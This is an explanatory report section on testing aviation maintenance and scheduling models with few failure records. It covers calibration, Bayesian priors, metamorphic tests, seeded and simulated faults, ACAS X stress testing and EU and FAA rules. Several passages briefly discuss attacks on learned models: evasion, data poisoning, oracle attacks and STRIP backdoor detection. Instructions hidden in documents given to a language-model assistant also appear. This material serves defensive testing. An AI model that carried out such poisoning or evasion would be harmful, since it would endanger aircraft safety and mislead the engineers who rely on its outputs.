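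Early replacement also makes some alarms impossible to score. If the model gives an alarm and mechanics replace the valve on schedule a week later, nobody knows whether it was about to fail. A workshop inspection of the removed valve could help, but only if the airline asks for one.

### How many records does a calibrated check need?

A small number of records also limits how well an airline can set an alarm threshold. In ConfGuard, the history check sends suspicious estimates of an engine's remaining life to a planner. Arunkumar and colleagues set its tolerance from the complete records of m engines that nobody had attacked. For a chosen target, the tolerance must satisfy

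(sum of the engines' false-escalation shares + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ target

where an engine's false-escalation share is the fraction of its estimates that the check wrongly sends to a planner. The extra 1 allows for the worst case on the next engine, in which the check wrongly escalates every estimate. Even if the check makes no mistakes on the m recorded engines, the left side is still 1/(m + 1). The airline therefore needs at least 1/target − 1 records, which is 19 for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

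Arunkumar and colleagues had only 50 engines in each calibration group. With so few, the formula gave an infinite tolerance at a 1% target for false escalations, so the check never escalated anything. It met the target but could not catch any attack.

The airline can also use records that do not end in failure. One valve record from each aircraft would give it 60, enough for a 5% target but not a 1% target. The 14 records that end in failure would alone be too few for either target.

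Counting by window instead of by trajectory caused too many false alarms in this experiment. When the researchers set the tolerance from individual windows, a version of the check that used five earlier estimates escalated 14.0% of normal windows on FD001, compared with a target of 5%. Setting the tolerance from whole trajectories lowered the rate to 3.4%.

The 5% target limits the average false-escalation rate across engines, so the rate for some engines can be much higher. The guarantee also depends on future engines resembling the recorded ones. In one simulation, engines switched between operating conditions. The false-escalation rate averaged 2.7% when the calibration engines switched in the same way and 4.0% when they did not. Both averages are below 5%, but the guarantee covers only the first case.

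The minimum of 19 records is enough to control an average over repeated calibrations, but 59 failures are needed for 95% confidence that one model's miss rate is at most 5%. The two numbers are therefore not comparable.

### Can other fleets' failures help?

The obvious way to get more failures is to pool them across airlines. If a second airline tested the same model on 45 failures and the model caught them all, the two airlines would have 59 failures with no misses, and the upper bound on the miss rate would drop to 5%.

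This calculation assumes that the model has the same miss rate in both fleets. Suppose it misses 15% of failures in the first fleet and none in the second. It would still have a 10% chance of catching all 14 of the first fleet's failures, and the pooled bound would then be 5%, below the first fleet's true rate of 15%. Such differences between fleets are plausible because sensor readings depend strongly on the aircraft's type, configuration and flying conditions, as Lin and colleagues point out.

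Pooling is easier to defend if the fleets use the same valve, fly similar routes and confirm failures the same way. The airline should still report its own 14 failures separately, so readers can see how much of the result depends on data from the other fleets.

### What does a Bayesian prior add?

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the miss rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. The prior lets the airline use other evidence, such as laboratory tests or experience with an older version of the model. The analysis assumes that the prior describes this evidence fairly.

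With so few failures, the prior can easily determine the answer. Suppose the assessor uses a beta prior with parameters 1 and 45, which puts 95% of the probability on miss rates below 6.4%. After 14 catches, that limit falls to 5.0%. An airline could then report a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 5%, but nearly all of that confidence came from the prior. After the same 14 catches, a prior that treats every miss rate as equally likely gives a limit of 18%, close to the bound calculated without a prior.

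*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the usual difficulty as finding a prior that captures all of an assessor's beliefs and nothing else. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that, in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports instead of a complete prior. The method considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the worst result.

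For example, suppose the assessor is 80% sure that the miss rate is at most 5% and has no other view. After 14 catches, their formula gives a probability of at least 94% that the model will catch the next failure, and at least 46% that it will catch all of the next 14. The worst-case prior puts the assessor's remaining 20% of belief on a miss rate of 11.8% for the first result and 10.0% for the second. Salako and Muhammad therefore stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim.

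The answer still depends on the 80%. If the assessor stated no belief, the worst-case probability of catching the next failure would be zero, however many the model had already caught. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that small departures from independence can have a large effect. Before relying on such a result, an airline should ask what evidence supports the stated belief and recalculate with a weaker belief.

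### What fourteen failures can show

A single failure record proves that a weakness exists if the tester can reproduce the missed failure. Engineers can start fixing the weakness without knowing how common it is.

A small sample can also provide strong evidence against a strong claim. Suppose a supplier says that its model misses 1% of failures, but the model misses two of the airline's 14. If the claim were true and the failures were independent, the chance of two or more misses would be less than 1%. The exact 95% lower bound on the miss rate is 2.6%, which is also above the supplier's figure. However, the sample gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could be anywhere from just above 1% to more than 10%.

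Testing two models on the same failures can also help show which is better. Suppose a new version catches all 14 and the old version misses six. If the two were equally good, each of the six disagreements would be equally likely to favour either version, and the chance that all six favoured the new one would be 1 in 64. That is reasonable evidence that the new version is better on failures like these. If the old version had missed only two, the chance would be 1 in 4, and the airline would need more failures to tell which version was better.

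## What can be tested without failure labels?

An airline can test a maintenance model without failure labels, which are records confirming when a component failed. It can check whether the model's predictions are consistent with each other, plant faults and see whether the model finds them, or count alarms on healthy components. These tests can reveal serious weaknesses, but a model that passes all of them may still miss real failures.

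### Metamorphic relations

Nobody can mark a prediction of 40 remaining flights right or wrong until the component fails. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the oracle problem, an oracle being any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Metamorphic testing gets around it by comparing outputs with each other. The tester needs a metamorphic relation, a rule stating how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. For example,

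f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε

means that the output f must not fall by more than a tolerance ε after the change φ. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) uses this form for hospital models, where φ might add ten years to a patient's age.

A maintenance model's predictions should not depend on the order of independent records, such as those of 60 different engines in one file. If the software fails to clear an LSTM network's running summary between engines, one engine's wear affects the next engine's prediction. Reordering the file can expose this mistake. But the flights within one engine's record are not independent, so shuffling them may change the prediction unless the software sorts them by date.

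Converting units correctly should also change nothing. Many models scale each reading x with

(x − min) / (max − min)

where min and max come from the training data. Converting every temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit turns x into 1.8x + 32. The 32s and the 1.8s cancel, so the scaled readings stay the same. If the tester converts only the new readings and leaves the training data alone, the prediction should change sharply. If it doesn't, the software may be taking min and max from the new readings, and an engine that runs 50 degrees too hot on every flight would look normal.

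Finally, predicted life should not rise without a repair. A tester can measure violations by adding up the rises:

Σ max(0, R(t) − R(t − 1))

where R(t) is the prediction after flight t. Predictions of 60, 58, 61 and 59 give a total of 3. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026) offers the same sum as an optional penalty during training.

The tester should apply this relation only while operating conditions stay the same, and should allow small rises. Otherwise, the test could reject a correct model. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) looks for changes in load, duty cycle or engine settings that would raise a vehicle's predicted life enough for it to finish its mission. Moving an aircraft engine to cooler routes might similarly lengthen its life without any repair. Estimates can also rise correctly when later readings show that wear is slower than it first appeared.

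*Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that such tests find real problems. It describes tests of a program that a business was using to predict computer outages. The program had already passed ordinary validation, but 19 relations uncovered eight previously unknown problems. For instance, the program failed a relation that shuffled the rows of data with their dates attached, and an adversarial one in which an algorithm searched for a slightly altered input that would double the forecast. The relations also caught 29 of 44 bugs planted in a similar program.

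Relations that require retraining need care because training is partly random. Dwarakanath and colleagues trained the same network ten times on the same data, and its forecast for one input ranged from 33 to 83. They proposed reporting a bug whenever a changed input gave a forecast outside 63.4 to 81.6. Two of their ten unchanged runs fell outside that range, so the rule would have reported bugs that did not exist. The range describes uncertainty about the average of ten runs, and single runs vary much more. A tester should compare averages over many runs, or test a finished model without retraining it.

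A model that always predicts 125 flights passes all three relations for maintenance models. *Gimitest* (2026) notes that metamorphic relations in general are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Smoothly declining output is not strong evidence of accuracy either. In *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025), the health indicators that moved most consistently in one direction often predicted remaining life poorly. For scheduling systems, the ROCO changes that can only make a problem easier are also metamorphic relations.

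### Seeded faults in records and on test rigs

A seeded fault is one the tester introduces deliberately. The cheapest way is to add it to recorded data. The tester takes a healthy component's record, adds the changes that engineers expect from a fault, and counts the flights until the alarm sounds.

Suppose a fault raises exhaust temperature by 0.2 degrees per flight and destroys the part after 40 flights. A model that sounds an alarm at 6 degrees above normal will do so after 30 flights, which leaves ten flights to arrange a removal. At 0.15 degrees per flight, the alarm sounds on the last flight, and at any slower rate the part fails before the alarm sounds. A search over growth rates can find this limit automatically.

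The result depends on whether the added changes resemble the real fault. If the model's designers trained it on the same engineers' estimates, the test may only confirm that the model learned them.

On test rigs, researchers use physically damaged parts instead of the estimates. *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) describes two public data sets of bearing vibrations. At Case Western Reserve University, researchers used electric sparks to cut flaws 0.007 to 0.021 inches wide into the inner ring, outer ring and balls. Of the 32 bearings in Paderborn University's set, six are healthy, 12 were damaged by researchers through drilling, engraving or spark-cutting, and 14 developed faults in accelerated life tests, which wear parts out faster than normal use.

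With the Paderborn set, researchers can measure how well results from artificial faults carry over to real ones. According to *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), its creators found that models trained on artificial damage performed poorly on natural damage. The 2025 study therefore left out the artificially damaged bearings. *A Robust Deep Learning System for Motor Bearing Fault Detection* (2023) uses a design that an airline could copy. It trains one model on artificial damage and another on real damage, then tests both on real damage. The difference between their scores shows how much accuracy the first model loses by learning from artificial faults.

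These experiments concern training, but a tester usually has a finished model and wants to know whether one that finds seeded faults will also find real ones. The poor transfer is a reason for doubt, because it suggests that the two kinds of damage produce different vibrations. An airline with even two or three naturally worn parts could test the model on those as well as on the machined ones.

Whole engines are much harder to test this way. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) puts the cost of accelerated life tests for turbofan engines at millions of dollars.

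### Simulated faults and N-CMAPSS

A simulator can wear out an engine at almost no cost, and the tester knows the true condition of every part. N-CMAPSS, the successor to C-MAPSS, feeds recorded flight profiles into a turbofan model and gradually reduces the efficiency and airflow of its components. According to *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026), N-CMAPSS keeps readings from the whole flight, including climb, cruise and descent, while C-MAPSS keeps one row per flight. Each file contains four channels of flight conditions, 14 measured sensors, the remaining life and the true health of the components. Nine usable files cover 99 engines and 7,473 flights. Some files simulate wear in a single component, such as the fan, and others in several.

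Leaving out random noise, the damage t flights after abnormal wear begins is

D(t) = exp(a · t^b) − 1

With the middle values that Cheng and Miao use (a = 0.002 and b = 1.5), damage after 50 flights is about 3.6 times the damage after 25. Because the tester knows when the wear began, which real records seldom show, they can check whether an alarm came soon afterward.

The simulation is unrealistic in ways that affect what a test can prove. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* notes that every engine runs to failure and has at least one deteriorating component. No engine in the data stays healthy throughout, and those that look healthy have not started to wear yet. *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference* (2025) adds that degradation stays constant within each flight, so the data cannot show damage developing between take-off and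 landing.

Wear is also unusually fast, according to Leyli-Abadi and colleagues. The quickest engine in each file fails only 33 to 52 flights after abnormal wear begins. A model that works well on these data may have trouble with a fault that develops over a thousand flights. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues consider the PHM2025 challenge data, which include simulated maintenance, more accurate, but those data contain only a handful of examples.

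A supplier's error figure on N-CMAPSS is hard to interpret without the details of the test. Cheng and Miao found that some studies used every reading while others used one in a thousand, and that several tested only one file with nine engines. Their own best network had an average error of 3.46 flights on these simulated engines, compared with 11.51 for the fuzzy tree. But Cheng and Miao capped the correct answer at 28 to 43 flights, depending on the file, and a low cap prevents large errors on healthy engines.

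### From a failure analysis to test cases

A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table in which engineers list the ways a part can fail, the causes and effects of each failure, and how anyone would notice it. It can include failures that the airline has never recorded. The 14 valve failures in the earlier example might all have been leaks, but an FMEA would also list sticking.

To turn a row into a test case, the tester asks engineers which readings the failure would change, in what order and how quickly. The tester then makes those changes in a healthy record and decides in advance what the model should do. The numbers in this table are invented.

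| Failure mode | Expected effect | Change to the healthy record | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve leaks | Pressure beyond the valve slowly falls | Lower the pressure by another 0.5% on each flight | Valve alarm within 20 flights |
| Valve sticks | Pressure rises late after the command to open | Delay the rise by 1 second, then 2, then 4 | Valve alarm before the delay reaches 4 seconds |
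| Pressure sensor fails | Pressure reading freezes, but temperature still responds | Freeze the pressure reading only | Sensor warning and no valve removal |

Interviews can add details that the table lacks. A tester might ask mechanics what they noticed before the last failure and which faults tend to disappear after a system restart. Suppose a mechanic remembers that valves stick on cold mornings but work normally by the second flight. The test case should then delay the pressure only on the first flight of a cold day. If the aircraft makes five flights a day and the model uses daily averages, a 4-second delay on that flight averages 0.8 seconds over the day, and the model may miss it.

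These tests cover only failures that somebody thought of, and the engineers may be wrong about the readings those failures would produce. Asking two engineers separately and testing both answers gives some idea of the uncertainty. If the airline has a record of even one real failure of that type, the tester should compare the simulation with it.

### Precursors and near misses

Events that usually come before a failure, or that nearly cause harm, are more common than failures and can partly substitute for them in testing. Aviation researchers often study near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, because collisions are so rare. The equivalent for valves might be one that still worked when mechanics removed it but that the workshop found worn beyond its limit.

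The airline then tests whether the model gave an alarm before each such removal. If it did so for 59 out of 59 worn valves, the upper bound on its miss rate for worn valves would be 5%. This bound applies only to valves that wear gradually. If 30% of failures come from a part that snaps without warning, the test doesn't measure how often the model misses those failures.

The way the airline finds worn valves can also bias the result. Suppose 100 valves are worn beyond the limit and the model flags 60. If the workshop inspects only flagged valves, it will find only those 60, and the model will appear to have caught every worn valve. The tester should therefore use valves that mechanics removed on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model had flagged them.

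### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the likeliest path to a failure. Likelihood matters because a search that is free to choose any disturbance can nearly always cause a failure. Suppose a system can fail after three independent events that each have a 10% chance, or after one event with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The three events together have a chance of 1 in 1,000, so the search should report that path.

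Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train a search program by giving it a score for each simulated run:

- at every step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose
- if the run ends in failure, it receives a large reward
- if the run ends safely, it loses points according to how far the run was from failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run scores highest. The last rule helps the program improve before it finds a failure.

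Testers used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a finished program whose internal state they could not read, so the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators instead, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising point and try a different continuation.

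For encounters between two aircraft, the researchers drew the starting positions and speeds from a statistical model of US radar data. For three aircraft, they spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle, all heading for the centre, and chose speeds and altitudes at random within set ranges. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The pilots obeyed their first instruction perfectly after five seconds, and later ones after three. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

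Some of the failures happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same instruction to climb and gained no separation. The software coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

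The 18% is not a collision risk, because the search started from positions likely to lead to trouble and then made them worse. Lee and colleagues describe most of the failures as extremely rare, and their simulator left out the early traffic alerts that would make some of them even rarer. In separate simulations with up to 75 million encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54% compared with the older system, TCAS.

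Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. Out of 27,000 paths in each direction, they found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. In some of the 28, ACAS X warned later than TCAS, a side effect of being designed to reduce unnecessary alerts. An airline could use the same comparison to find failures that a software update introduces.

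Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). The review stresses that the method gives no guarantee because it does not try every scenario.

### What a maintenance or scheduling simulator would need

To use this method, an airline would need a simulator that contains the actual software under test and can repeat a run exactly. The airline would also need to define a failure, measure how close each safe run came to one, and give every disturbance a realistic probability.

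For maintenance, a failure could be a component breaking before anyone removes it, and the distance from failure could be the number of flights the component had left when it was removed. Disturbances would include faster wear, sensor drift, lost data and a late spare part. The simulator would also have to include the planner and the hangar, because an alarm can prevent a failure only if the airline can act on it in time.

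*Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) uses a simple simulator that could be a starting point. It draws each component's life from a normal distribution with a mean of 225 and a standard deviation of 40, then multiplies the true remaining life by a random error to get the prediction. The errors at different times can be correlated, which makes long runs of missed alarms much more likely. For example, if errors suppress the alarm on 30% of flights, the chance of ten flights in a row without an alarm is about 6 in a million when the errors are independent, but 30% when each engine's error never changes. For adaptive stress testing, the airline would replace the random-error formula with its real maintenance model, since otherwise the search would find weaknesses in the formula.

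For scheduling, a failure could be a missed inspection, and the distance from failure could be the flight hours left before the inspection is due. The disturbances would be delays, airport closures, sick crews and slow repairs. Lee and colleagues treat disturbances at different steps as independent once the simulator's current state is known, so a storm that causes several delays has to be part of that state. Otherwise, ten delays on one afternoon would be modeled as unrelated events, and the search would probably exclude the combination as too unlikely to report.

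### Tests on healthy data

Healthy flights are the only data that every airline has in quantity. The tester can find flights that are almost certainly healthy by choosing components that later flew for a long time without a repair. If a valve flew another 500 flights without a repair, any alarm before them was false. The same records can disprove predictions of how many flights a component has left, without a failure label. If the model predicted 40 more flights and the valve flew 100, the prediction was at least 60 flights too low.

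The tester can also measure output stability by changing sensor readings by no more than normal sensor noise and recording how far the prediction moves. Large movements show that the model is unreliable, but a stable model may still miss failures. Because predicted remaining life is usually capped at 125 flights, noise may hardly affect the predictions for healthy engines. The same noise could still move the prediction by several flights when accuracy matters, such as when an engine has 20 flights left.

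A steady prediction can hide a failure, as it did with the fuzzy tree. When its developers trained it without the file in which only the fan wears out, its error on those engines was 19.59 flights, compared with 10 to 13 for the other files they held out. Its estimate of remaining life stayed near the maximum while the fan wore out. The estimate still moved in roughly the right direction (its rank correlation with true remaining life was 0.72), so the model might have passed a test that checked only for a general decline. A tester can catch this kind of failure by pairing every stability test with a seeded fault. The prediction should barely change with added noise but fall clearly with the fault.

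Unreliable labels can make a good anomaly detector look worse than a poor one. Suppose an airline labels 10,000 flights as healthy, but 100 of them came before faults that nobody recorded. A detector that catches 80 of those and gives ten false alarms on flights that really were healthy will appear to have 90 false alarms. A weaker detector that catches only 20 and gives the same ten false alarms will appear to have 30. The airline benchmark by Lin and colleagues takes its labels from maintenance logs, so it could penalise a detector for finding a fault that nobody logged. An airline can correct for this by having engineers inspect random samples of the components that raised alarms and of those that did not.

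## What do aviation rules and standards ask for?

European law requires airlines and maintenance organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect safety, including risks to the data used in their forecasts and schedules. It does not specifically require adversarial tests. The documents that describe such tests are guidance, proposals and draft standards.

| Document | Subject | Status |
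|---|---|---|
| Part-IS (two EU regulations) | Information security in aviation organisations | Binding, one since 16 October 2025 and the other since 22 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act | AI in all sectors | In force since 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages |
| NPA 2025-07 (Notice of Proposed Amendment) | AI in aviation | EASA proposal of 10 November 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Draft European standard of May 2026 |
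| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation products that contain AI | Standard in development, with a target date of December 2026 |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Machine learning in aviation | EASA guidance of March 2024 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | More AI techniques and higher automation | Draft EASA guidance of June 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | The US regulator's plans for AI safety | Policy document of July 2024 |

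### EASA's three security objectives

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 has three objectives on attacks against learned models. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but may refer to it in individual approval projects. The objectives apply to the "applicant", the company seeking EASA's approval.

Under IS-01, the applicant should identify the information-security risks that could affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. EASA lists evasion, poisoning and what it calls "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker sends chosen inputs to a model and studies the outputs. It warns that the attacker can use the results to design an evasion or poisoning attack, as well as to steal intellectual property.

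IS-02 asks the applicant to document how it will deal with each risk. IS-03 then asks for evidence that the protections work and reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

For the hypothetical engine with 20 flights left, the applicant would first list who could alter the readings, such as a contractor with access to the database, and might then add an outlier detector. A convincing check under IS-03 would search for missed failures with that detector switched on, rather than just replay old attack files.

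EASA's example of a check for poisoning is STRIP, which blends an input with others and looks for predictions that hardly change, a possible sign of a backdoor. STRIP would probably not detect a repair shop that records failures as routine removals, because those false records contain no hidden pattern that triggers a backdoor.

EASA also states that "no commonly recognised protection measures" have proved effective in all cases. It therefore expects the protection of an AI system to weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology, and wants systems to fail safely when a new kind of attack succeeds. For example, an engine forecaster could return to fixed inspection intervals whenever its data checks fail. The expected loss of protection is also a reason to repeat a security test during the system's life.

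### Adversarial cases under LM-13

For evasion attacks, EASA refers to anticipated means of compliance LM-13-1, which is one way to satisfy LM-13, the objective on robustness in adverse conditions. EASA recommends test cases at the edges of the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is meant to work), cases outside it, and "adversarial" cases, which it defines as ones that do not come from the requirements but may affect the system's expected behaviour. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so a bad combination of ordinary sensor faults would count.

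EASA suggests finding such cases with an optimisation algorithm that imitates an adversary. One option is mixed-integer linear programming, which planners also use for schedules. The developer can add the inputs the algorithm finds to the training data and retrain the model. EASA notes that formal methods currently seem limited to local evaluations, which check a model's behaviour around particular inputs. For example, a proof for one engine's readings would not cover another engine's.

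LM-13 sets no perturbation budget, minimum search effort or pass mark, so two suppliers could both report that they had tested adversarial cases even if their searches differed greatly in quality. A weak attack can make a defence look strong, as some of Kundu and colleagues' results suggest.

EASA's robustness objectives don't specifically suggest adversarial cases for models that a company buys ready to run, though the three security objectives still cover attacks on them. After training, a developer converts a model into the version that will run, and objective IMP-10 is to check the robustness of that version again. EASA's examples for IMP-10 are edge cases and out-of-domain cases, not adversarial ones. When a company builds another supplier's ready-to-run model into its system, EASA drops LM-13 and keeps IMP-10.

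### What would NPA 2025-07 change?

NPA 2025-07 would create detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance on trustworthy AI. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, names Concept Paper Issue 02 as the basis, so its security objectives may well carry over.

EASA described the proposal's main robustness provisions to the training magazine Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*. Organisations would have to verify performance and robustness, define the conditions in which a system will operate, and monitor it in service. The proposal also addresses how a system behaves when it receives data from outside those conditions. Neither these comments nor EASA's own summary of the proposal mentions deliberate attacks, so a tester should check the specifications themselves for the provisions on evasion and poisoning.

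The proposal would also prevent certified systems from learning continuously while in use. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each update through a documented change process. Engineers could then inspect new training data, but poisoned records would remain unless someone found them.

The first version covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI will come later. An engine forecaster trained on past failures is therefore within the technical scope, but a maintenance assistant based on a language model is not yet. EASA (2026) has since extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI in Proposed Issue 03, on which comments closed on 12 August. The new issue also renames objectives, so a test report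 should cite the issue number as well as the objective. For example, DM-07 on data verification becomes SU-DM-06, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026).

The consultation has not yet produced a final rule. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them when it held its conference in September. By then, EASA had also not released the second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

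The second proposal may matter more than the first for ground-based tools. EASA's terms of reference, dated 11 September 2024, list the regulations on continuing airworthiness, air operations and information security (Part-IS) among those it intends to amend, and aircraft operators and maintenance organisations among the affected parties.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Paragraph 5 covers data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws.

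These requirements mostly reach aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act changes the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards such rules. It is unclear whether an engine forecast on an airline's server would count as a safety component, since the server is not part of the aircraft. It may depend on whether the airline uses the forecast to postpone inspections.

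Crew schedulers could fall under the Act more directly, because Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A scheduler that considers only qualifications, locations and duty limits is probably outside this category, but one that builds rosters around predictions of which pilots will call in sick might be inside it. Article 15 would then apply directly. A conventional optimiser may not count as AI, because the Act's definition covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs.

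The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. Mandarà and Gogni explain in *Digital Omnibus On AI* that the Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether standards and guidance were ready, while Parliament preferred fixed dates. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026 and sets dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), included amendments to the Basic Regulation as well as the AI Act. An airline should check the current text of both laws rather than rely on the 2024 version of Article 108.

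### What prEN 18282 adds

The draft standard prEN 18282 would give companies a practical way to meet the security requirements of Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each main type of attack. The draft has separate clauses on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, red-team exercises, the attacker's assumed knowledge and the acceptance criteria. The last two are useful to an airline because EASA's LM-13 does not specify them.

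European standards bodies opened the draft for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. If the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. An aviation authority might not accept this as proof of compliance with an aviation rule.

The standard is for high-risk systems, but developers of other systems can use it voluntarily. It allows alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided the developer justifies them in the technical documentation. Tools for testing sensor forecasts are less mature than those for testing images, so suppliers of maintenance models may use this exception often.

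### Part-IS

Part-IS is the binding law that most clearly affects airlines today. It requires organisations to identify and treat information-security risks that could affect aviation safety. EASA gives its start dates as 16 October 2025 under Regulation 2022/1645 and 22 February 2026 under Regulation 2023/203.

The later regulation covers most airlines and approved maintenance organisations, as well as continuing airworthiness management organisations, which track what maintenance each aircraft needs. Some organisations that work only with light aircraft are exempt. The earlier regulation covers airport operators and companies that design or manufacture aircraft and parts. Neither regulation directly binds a software supplier with no aviation approval, but the supplier's airline customer has to consider the risks that the supplier's access creates.

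An airline could comply with Part-IS without testing its model. For example, it might find in its risk assessment that someone with a stolen login could alter engine readings, and respond with stronger passwords and digitally signed files. Unlike these measures, an adversarial test would show how many flights an alteration could delay a removal alarm, which would help the airline decide how serious the risk is. Part-IS also concerns information security, so a slowly drifting sensor fits more naturally under the airline's ordinary safety management.

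EASA has separate guidance, AMC 20-42, for security risks to systems on the aircraft. Issue 02 suggests applying the principles of AMC 20-42 to AI in other areas until EASA writes dedicated guidance for those areas.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set out its approach to AI in a July 2024 roadmap, cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks. The roadmap favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning. It does not require adversarial testing.

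Both regulators need a replacement for the parts of conventional software standards that do not fit machine learning. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, expects developers to trace each requirement through the design to the code. This does not work for a neural network, because training determines its weights. The European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE are developing a joint standard for AI, ED-324/ARP6983. It was unfinished in June 2026, with a target date of December. Because the standard is for safety-related aviation products, an office-based crew scheduler may never need to meet it.

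The FAA's own use of AI has also drawn criticism. On 13 October 2026, 23 Democratic members of the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to review an air-traffic tool called SMART, including how the FAA assessed its risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). The lawmakers fear that SMART could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Their letter is not evidence that the tool has failed. SMART does not plan maintenance or crews, but the FAA is introducing it in airlines' network operations centres as well as control towers, so its errors could affect how an airline recovers from a disruption.

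### What applies to a ground-based tool?

European rules already hold an airline responsible for the outcome of its planning. An aircraft must have its required inspections on time, and a crew must stay within its duty limits, whichever program produced the plan. If a typing error causes an aircraft to run 20 hours past an inspection deadline, the airline has broken the rule even though the solver worked correctly. These rules do not specify how to test the solver.

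The table applies the European provisions to four ground-based tools.

| Tool | Applies now | Might apply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure predictor | Part-IS and maintenance rules | NPA 2025-07 and EASA's second proposal | No required test of how altered or faulty readings delay an alarm |
| Conventional maintenance planner | Part-IS and inspection deadlines | Future EASA rules, if they cover this kind of program | No required search for problems that the solver handles badly |
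| Crew scheduler | Part-IS and duty limits | Article 15 directly, if the system uses personal traits or behaviour | No required test with outdated crew locations |
| Language-model assistant | Part-IS and maintenance rules | Later EASA rules on generative AI | No required test for instructions hidden in documents |

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need formal qualification (evidence that it is reliable enough for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

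By this test, the same predictor could be treated differently at two airlines. If one airline uses it only to add inspections to its normal maintenance programme, that programme still protects against a failure the predictor misses. An airline that uses it to lengthen inspection intervals is relying on the prediction, so it has a much stronger reason to qualify the tool.

A legality check might provide the independent verification for a planner or crew scheduler, but not if it reads the same records as the solver, as it did with the mistyped 140 hours.

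### Should the duties be proportionate or stricter?

EASA argues that the effort required should depend on the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system. It also notes that some AI applications make aviation safer, so excessive requirements can reduce safety. If a good inspection tool took two extra years to approve, the airline would miss defects during that time that the tool could have found.

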